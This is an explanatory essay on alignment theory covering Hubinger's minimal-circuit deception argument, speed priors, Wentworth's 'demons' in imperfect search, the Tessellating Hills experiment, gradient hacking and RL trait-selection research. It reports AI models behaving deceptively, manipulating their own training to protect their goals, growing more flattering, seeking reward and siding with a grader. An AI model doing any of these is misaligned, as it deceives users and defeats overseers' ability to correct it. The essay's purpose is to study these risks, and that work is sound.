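Hubinger treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, a probability for each starting state, probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step. A policy chooses an action in every state, and its value *V* is the total reward it can expect. Hubinger calls a policy deceptive if there is at least one state in which it behaves deceptively. The argument then runs as follows:

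1. Take a set of *N* tasks. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value across them is at least *B*. Assume that it works by searching for a policy that suits the task at hand and then running that policy.
2. Assume that on one of these tasks, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Join all the tasks into a single large task, T\*. Each run of T\* begins in one of the original tasks, chosen with probability 1/*N*, and stays there, because no action leads from one task to another.
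4. The value of any policy π in T\* is then its average value across the original tasks: *V*_T\*(π) = (1/*N*) × [*V*_T1(π) + … + *V*_TN(π)].
5. A circuit therefore reaches *B* in T\* exactly when it averages at least *B* across the set. The same circuits qualify, so the smallest of them is π_learn again.
6. T\* includes every state of T_bad, so the minimal circuit for T\* is deceptive.

For example, a circuit that earns rewards of 8, 9 and 4 on three separate tasks averages 7. In the joined task it has a one-in-three chance of starting in each of them, so its expected reward is also 7.

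Steps 3 to 6 are uncontroversial but add very little to the assumptions. A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it works just as well if "deceptive" is replaced with any other description of a policy's behavior. It also doesn't use the fact that π_learn searches. The proof shows that if the minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive minimal circuit. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. The two open questions are therefore equivalent, and the proof doesn't settle either of them.

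Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general. He replied that the search is there to give a plausible reason for believing the assumptions.

### Would the smallest circuit learn anything?

Hubinger's reason involves meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Suppose each task is to classify an image using training examples that come with it. The smallest circuit that solves all such tasks might well contain a learning algorithm, since that is how people solve them.

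A minimal circuit can still find policies that are not minimal. The circuit needs enough gates to run whatever policy its search returns, so returning a smaller policy wouldn't make the circuit smaller. The search will tend to settle on policies that are quick to find, and Hubinger expects these to be simple ones. That would bring back the preference for simplicity that selecting for small circuits was supposed to avoid. The second assumption is then plausible to the extent that one already believes simple solutions to hard problems are likely to be misaligned optimizers. Hubinger notes that this belief doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

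A sharper objection to the first assumption was that the smallest circuit would have no reason to learn a policy if it could have the right one built in. People use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier by hand, but the smallest circuit need not be one that a person could write. It could store the answers in a lookup table, or identify the task and run a built-in policy for it.

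Hubinger answers that a table of built-in policies grows with every task, whereas a learning algorithm stays the same size. Suppose a learning algorithm takes 1,000,000 gates and each built-in policy takes 500. Building in the policies then takes fewer gates only if there are fewer than 2,000 tasks. Hubinger's other example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. For a large enough set of such functions, it is hard to imagine a table doing better than something like gradient descent.

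This rules out simple lookup tables. In the image example, the training examples are part of the input, and if they take up 10,000 bits, there are 2^10,000 possible sets of them, far too many to store. The commenter accepted that a table would lose when the inputs are unlimited, but still expected a collection of very good heuristics to beat general-purpose learning, which nobody has ruled out. The convex example supports only the first assumption, because its search returns the lowest point of a convex function, and a point can't deceive anyone.

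In June 2021, Christiano wrote that he found Hubinger's argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive reasonably convincing, but he asked whether the search for small circuits itself caused the deception. In Hubinger's argument, the deception comes from a different search, which runs inside the circuit. If selecting for small circuits is safe, developers might be able to make the inner search select for them too.

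Christiano sketched one way this could happen. Suppose a model trained by some safe method makes a long-range forecast that its human evaluator can't check. The model got the forecast by searching unsafely for a predictor that did well on past data, when it could have used the safe method to find one that did equally well. An evaluator who understands why the safe method matters will trust the safely found predictor more wherever the two disagree, and will score the model accordingly. Training would then push the model toward searching safely. Christiano considered it totally unclear whether this would work, but plausible enough that Hubinger's argument shouldn't scare people away from the approach.

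### Passing the preference on

A speed prior is a preference for candidates that use little computation. In 2022, several people worked on making a learned search inherit such a preference, a task Hubinger had called "forwarding the guarantee".

James Lucassen tried a toy model in which the inner search gives every program on its list one more step, adds a new program, and repeats. This favors programs that are both short and fast. Lucassen wanted to weight shortness and speed so that the best search under that weighting would apply the same weighting to the programs it searched. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports that the results were too discontinuous to be much help.

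Lucassen also considered circuits in which each gate can send its output to only one place. Different tasks then can't share intermediate results, so the smallest overall circuit must contain the smallest part for each task, and the preference for small circuits passes on to the parts. But such a circuit must recompute a result every time it needs it, which probably makes it too restricted to generalize or to solve interesting problems.

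Paul Colognese, in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (July 2022), argued that deceptive programs have to use computation to plan their deception, so favoring fast programs may select against them. But a limit on the most computation a program may use on any input still lets it plan deception on easy inputs, which is the loophole in the Paul example. Colognese therefore preferred to penalize average computation, so that wasted steps count against a program on every input. Rare events barely affect an average, though. A program that uses 1,000 extra steps on one input in a million raises its average by only 0.001 steps, plus whatever steps it uses to check whether it has reached that input.

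Hubinger's own assessment, in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (March 2022), is skeptical. A model with memory can work out once that it should please its trainers, store the conclusion, and from then on only look it up. Strong pressure for speed also tends to produce systems that fail in new situations. Suppose a model learns to predict balls bouncing around a box, and in training each ball meets only its near neighbors. The fastest solution checks only for collisions between neighbors, so it fails once the balls mix. Developers can soften the pressure by adding a preference for simplicity, but then they need to find the right balance. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, published the following month, is more hopeful about such a mixture. Hubinger still thought a push toward speed would probably make systems safer, but possibly also less capable, and doubted it could solve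 the problem alone.

Recent writing on AI safety still refers to the idea. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, linked to *Musings on the Speed Prior* in its February 2025 list of research it wanted to support, and an August 2026 retrospective on AI alignment cites *Open question*.

Ordinary training doesn't look for minimal circuits. Developers usually fix the size of a network in advance, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters without removing any. One pass through the network takes about the same computation whether or not part of it is scheming, so training puts little direct pressure on a daemon to use fewer gates.

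## Self-reinforcing patterns in imperfect search

Solomonoff induction weighs every program, and a minimal circuit is by definition the smallest one that exists, so both ideas assume an exhaustive search. Gradient descent misses almost all the alternatives because it works only from small changes to the network it already has. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this weakness can produce a distinct kind of demon, which doesn't have to be intelligent.

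Gradient descent is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape where each position is one setting of a network's parameters and the height is the loss, the network's error on its training task. At each step, the algorithm measures the slope at its current position and moves a short way down. It has no information about anything farther away, so it misses a deep valley behind a low ridge unless a random kick carries it over. Training supplies such kicks because each step usually measures the slope on a small random sample of the data. The network's landscape has one horizontal direction for every parameter, instead of the two in a physical landscape.

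### How a demon forms

Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) begins with a fable about this ball. At first, the ridges along its route are there by chance. Sometimes two ridges push the ball in different directions, and it follows one of them. Over a long descent, it tends to end up beside ridges that steer it effectively, such as tall ones and ones that lead it away from other ridges. Eventually it creeps along a twisting, almost level path between high walls, with much lower ground beyond them.

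The fable has four parts:

1. An optimization process, here gradient descent.
2. A flaw in its search. Gradient descent uses only local information.
3. Something that exploits the flaw. A high wall keeps the ball from reaching a steep drop.
4. A feedback loop that improves the exploitation. The better a pattern steers the ball, the longer the ball stays with it and the more that pattern determines where the ball goes next.

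Wentworth's first real example is metabolism. Chemical systems tend toward states with less free energy, the energy available to do work, but they get there by small random changes. Many reactions that would release free energy rarely happen because the molecules must get over an energy barrier, which is why paper can sit in air for centuries without burning. A chemical that lowers a barrier can therefore change the course of the whole system. At room temperature, lowering a barrier by about 6 kilojoules per mole makes a reaction roughly ten times faster. On the early Earth, some chemicals happened to change the barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. The copies changed more barriers, and the result was life, which stores free energy that the original process would have used up.

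The second example is selfish genes. Natural selection favors genes that help an organism reproduce, but it works on a random sample, since each offspring gets only one of a parent's two versions of most genes. A version that raises its own odds of being passed on can spread without helping the organism. Wentworth mentions a gene that causes its carriers to have mostly sons, which could spread until the species dies out.

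A commenter doubted this, arguing that each daughter brings more grandchildren as females become rarer, so selection should start to favor daughters. But the gene can sit on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit. A Y chromosome that makes all of a male's offspring sons is passed to all of them instead of the usual half, so it doubles relative to its rivals in each generation, however scarce females become. If one male in a thousand carried it at the start, about half would carry it after ten generations.

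Wentworth also applies the pattern to companies, which search for profit by trying what sounds good to managers. Some actions that make managers look good also change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it easier for them to look good without increasing profit.

### Demons and ordinary traps

Gradient descent can get stuck in local minima, valleys that are lower than everything nearby but not the lowest in the landscape. In the discussion below the post, a commenter asked how a demon differs from one of these. Wentworth answered that it arises through a different process. A ball that rolls into the first pit on its route has undergone no selection. A demon requires several patterns that would steer the ball in different directions, where those that steer it better systematically win. It also requires a landscape in which a ridge that steers the ball well now will probably continue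 to do so. If the surface were pure noise, success at one point would not help predict success at the next. Wentworth didn't know how to turn this into a measurable condition and left it as the main open question.

EURISKO, a famous case from early AI research, probably falls short of this standard. Douglas Lenat built the program in the early 1980s to invent rules of thumb and score each one for usefulness. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, so the program used it more often. The case includes a flaw, an exploit and some self-reinforcement, but the commenter who had asked about local minima bet that EURISKO would have stayed stuck on this trick, because no better version would have come along to replace it.

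Another commenter objected that creating a feedback loop is not the same as being an optimizer, so an account of demons should explain how they deliberately choose to reinforce themselves. The first point is right, since a ridge doesn't search through options and would not count as a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. But Wentworth claims that the selection among ridges is the second optimizer, as evolution is in the metabolism example, and that individual demons may or may not be intelligent. The demand for deliberate choice also seems too strong, because a gene on the Y chromosome can wipe out a population without choosing anything.

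### The Tessellating Hills experiment

In February 2020, a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil tried to grow a demon in a landscape simple enough to understand completely. The experiment, called Tessellating Hills, used no neural network. It ran gradient descent on this loss:

*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + ε × [*x*₁ × splotch₁(*x*) + … + *x*₁₆ × splotch₁₆(*x*)]

The ball's position *x* has 17 coordinates. The first term makes the loss fall by 1 for every unit that *x*₀ increases, so the ball mainly tends to move along *x*₀ forever. Each "splotch" is a pattern of hills made by adding five random waves, and it repeats every 2π (about 6.3) units in every direction. The constant ε is only 0.0025, so the hills are very low near the start, where *x*₁ to *x*₁₆ are all zero.

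Feedback is possible because each pattern is multiplied by its own coordinate. Splotch₇, for example, gets stronger as the ball moves away from zero along *x*₇. If its ridges happen to turn some of the ball's motion along *x*₀ into motion along *x*₇, the pattern gets stronger, which turns the ball further, and so on.

Every step had a fixed length of 0.2 in the downhill direction, plus a random kick of about the same size. Over 5,000 steps, the run went through three phases:

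- Until about step 2,500, *x*₀ rose steadily and the other coordinates wandered more or less at random.
- Between about 2,500 and 4,000, a combination of patterns reinforced itself and grew rapidly, although the growth slowed after 3,500.
- From about 4,000 on, the ball was stuck in a local valley. DaemonicSigil expected it to stay there indefinitely.

A rough calculation shows how far a pattern has to grow before it can stop the ball. Along *x*₀, each wave repeats 0, 1 or 2 times in every 2π units, in either direction, and the average square of that number is 2. The waves' random strengths contribute an average factor of 1, so five waves together give an average squared slope of 10. A splotch's typical slope along *x*₀ is therefore √10, or about 3.2. The loss scales this slope to 3.2 × 0.0025 × *x*_j for pattern *j*. The pull along *x*₀ has a slope of 1, so a single pattern can typically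 cancel it when *x*_j is near 126, which is 20 periods from the start. At 10 periods, it cancels about half.

Several patterns can also do this together. Their random slopes combine, so the threshold, again about 126, applies to the ball's total sideways distance from zero. If all 16 coordinates grew equally, each would need to reach only about 32.

Random kicks alone would take roughly 400,000 steps to carry the ball that far, but in the experiment it got stuck after 4,000, so the patterns must have steered the ball toward places where they were stronger.

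### Doubts about the experiment

It is less clear that the patterns competed, which Wentworth's definition requires. A reader reran the code with only one pattern, so that the landscape could be drawn, and saw the same kind of behavior even though there was nothing to select from. DaemonicSigil worried about this too, then tried other sets of random waves and found some that produced no demon. This was reassuring, because if only some patterns can grow, those should take over when there are 16.

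A reply disputed this evidence. In the set of waves that DaemonicSigil mentioned, the ridges ran exactly at right angles to *x*₀, so they couldn't deflect the ball sideways. Such an alignment becomes very unlikely with more dimensions. Even with those waves, progress dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps. The reply suggested a simpler explanation, that the ball catches on the first slanted ridge it meets, without any serious selection.

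The one-pattern rerun is weaker evidence about the original than it looks, because it also raised ε to 0.10. By the same calculation, a pattern 40 times stronger can cancel the pull only about 3 units from zero, and random kicks alone would typically cover that distance in about 500 steps. The rerun shows that a ball can get stuck without competition, not that the original ball did. A better test, which none of the reruns did, would run each of the 16 patterns alone, rank them by how fast they grow, and check whether the fastest ones take over in the full landscape.

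Another reader suspected that the fixed step size was causing the slowdown. In ordinary gradient descent, a steeper slope produces a longer step. Here every step is the same length, so when the sideways slope is steep, most of the step goes sideways. If the sideways slope is three times the slope along *x*₀, the ball's progress along *x*₀ falls from 0.2 to about 0.06 per step, even though the pull along *x*₀ is unchanged. The reader thought the ball might be circling the center of a well while *x*₀ crept forward, but DaemonicSigil zoomed in on the graphs and found only noise. Someone else pointed out that the patterns also vary along *x*₀, so they can directly oppose the pull in that direction. The fixed step probably contributed to the slowdown, but strong enough patterns can stop a ball completely without it.

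DaemonicSigil called the model "pretty contrived" and said it shed little light on how common demons are. Its most contrived feature is the multiplication by *x*_j, which guarantees that, for each pattern, moving in some direction strengthens it. Nobody has shown that a neural network's landscape has this property.

### Whether neural networks have demons

In a long reply to Yudkowsky in March 2023, Quintin Pope, a much more optimistic alignment researcher, objected that the experiment's setup was extremely unnatural and that deep learning is famous for avoiding local minima when networks have many parameters.

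The usual explanation for this is that the ground must rise in every direction around a trap. Suppose each direction had an independent, even chance of curving upward at a point where the ground is level. With 16 directions, about one such point in 65,000 would be a trap, and with 1,000 directions, about one in 10^301. Real directions aren't independent, but the example shows why traps are less likely when there are more directions. A commenter on Pope's post made a similar point, that a wall without gaps is hard to build in a space with so many ways around it.

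Pope also cited a rerun by Ulisse Mini, who raised the number of pattern dimensions from 16 to 1,000 and the number of steps to 10,000. Pope thought the very different results weakly suggested that demons form less readily in more dimensions. Mini said the ball seemed to be on its way to a minimum, and was unsure whether the other settings should have changed too. A single unfinished run is weak evidence either way. In this landscape, the patterns can typically cancel the pull at a sideways distance of about 126, regardless of the number of dimensions.

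The argument from many dimensions works best against traps that arise by chance. Wentworth's demons are supposed to arise by selection, which could find rare exceptions. They also don't have to enclose the ball completely, since a long, nearly level valley would waste just as much training. One commenter thought that existing techniques for escaping local minima would solve the problem. Wentworth replied that any imperfect search should be vulnerable, but that the demons would look different depending on what the search can detect. Still, Pope is right that no one has produced a clear case of a demon in a very large network, even though many people have trained such networks.

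Pope also argues that if deep learning produces such patterns, the brain probably does too, and that they might be part of how people come to have values. If so, preventing them in AI could be disastrous. This argument is about whether demons would be harmful, not whether they occur, and it is as speculative as the worry that they would be harmful.

A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out another limit. Developers can restart training, return to an earlier copy of the model or run several searches at once, so a demon in a training run can waste their time but can't trap them forever, whereas metabolism had no such reset. These options help only if someone notices the run has gone wrong, and a run that settles on a mediocre solution may look like one that has finished.

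### Meiotic drive and gradient hacking

The evidence for demons is much stronger in biology. Meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two versions of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. A gene that is passed on more often than that shows meiotic drive. Holly Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) describes a case in mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype. It poisons sperm that lack it and protects sperm that carry it. The surviving sperm swim badly, but the cluster still spreads because the sperm without it are dead.

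Suppose such a gene gets into 90% of a male's sperm but reduces his number of offspring by 20%. If a normal male has 100 offspring, a male with the gene has 80, and 72 of them inherit it. An ordinary version of the gene, which gets into half the sperm, would reach only 50 of the normal male's offspring. The gene therefore spreads even though every male that carries it has fewer offspring.

Meiotic drive is a demon in Wentworth's sense, since different versions of genes compete and selection keeps those that cheat better. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, describes two kinds of gradient hacking, in which a model or part of a model influences how training changes it. In the first, the model is an agent that understands training and manipulates its own performance to protect its goals, much like the deceptively aligned models that Hubinger and colleagues described. In the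 second, some circuits in the network resist being rewritten, and they may become better at resisting over time. Elmore likens only the second kind to meiotic drive. A commenter thought it also matched the "now-forgotten" idea of an optimization daemon.

The second kind would be a demon, but Elmore presents it as speculation. The comparison also has a serious gap, because a driving gene spreads by getting more copies of itself into the next generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters in place and copies nothing. Elmore expects resistant circuits where training doesn't reach part of the model, or where disturbing a circuit would increase the loss. But disturbing any useful circuit increases the loss, so evidence for a demon would have to show that a circuit had become hard to remove for some reason other than its usefulness.

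Recombination helps protect organisms against self-reinforcing groups of genes. It shuffles genes in every generation, so a gene can't depend for long on being inherited with the same other genes, and the genes that last are mostly those that help build a good organism in many combinations. The t haplotype is an exception because a reversed stretch of chromosome keeps its genes together. Elmore finds no direct counterpart to recombination in gradient descent. A commenter suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout might break up a group of cooperating circuits, but it might also favor groups with redundant parts.

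### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Research from late 2026 measures selection in the training of language models directly, although most of it doesn't concern demons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. It uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness.

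Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. These earn an average reward of 0.6 and the rest earn 0.5, perhaps because the flattering answers also happen to be more thorough. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.025, and the average reward is 0.55. If training reweighted the answers in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering ones would rise by 0.025/0.55, from 50% to about 54.5%. Flattery would become more common without being rewarded itself or doing anything to cause the increase, whereas a demon influences the search in which it arises.

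In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several training setups and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reasoning aimed at earning reward, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes this reasoning more likely to emerge. In the model, even reasoning that is rare before training can become dominant if training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is, the more diversity it needs.

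This is selection among behaviors, and a reward-seeking strategy can be selected because it earns more reward, without exploiting a flaw in the search or making other strategies harder to find. The framework could help explain why the late o3 snapshots sided with their grader, but a full explanation of that kind would not involve a daemon.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates an effect that comes closer to being a demon, "rich-get-richer dynamics". Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model uses one strategy in 90% of its attempts and an equally good one in 10%, the first gets nine times as many chances to earn reward. It may then become so common that the model almost never tries the other, or a third strategy that would have been better than both. This feedback loop exploits a flaw in the search. But the winning strategy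 would be a demon in Wentworth's sense only if it also came from a competition that favors strategies for keeping the model from trying alternatives, and a head start alone doesn't provide that.
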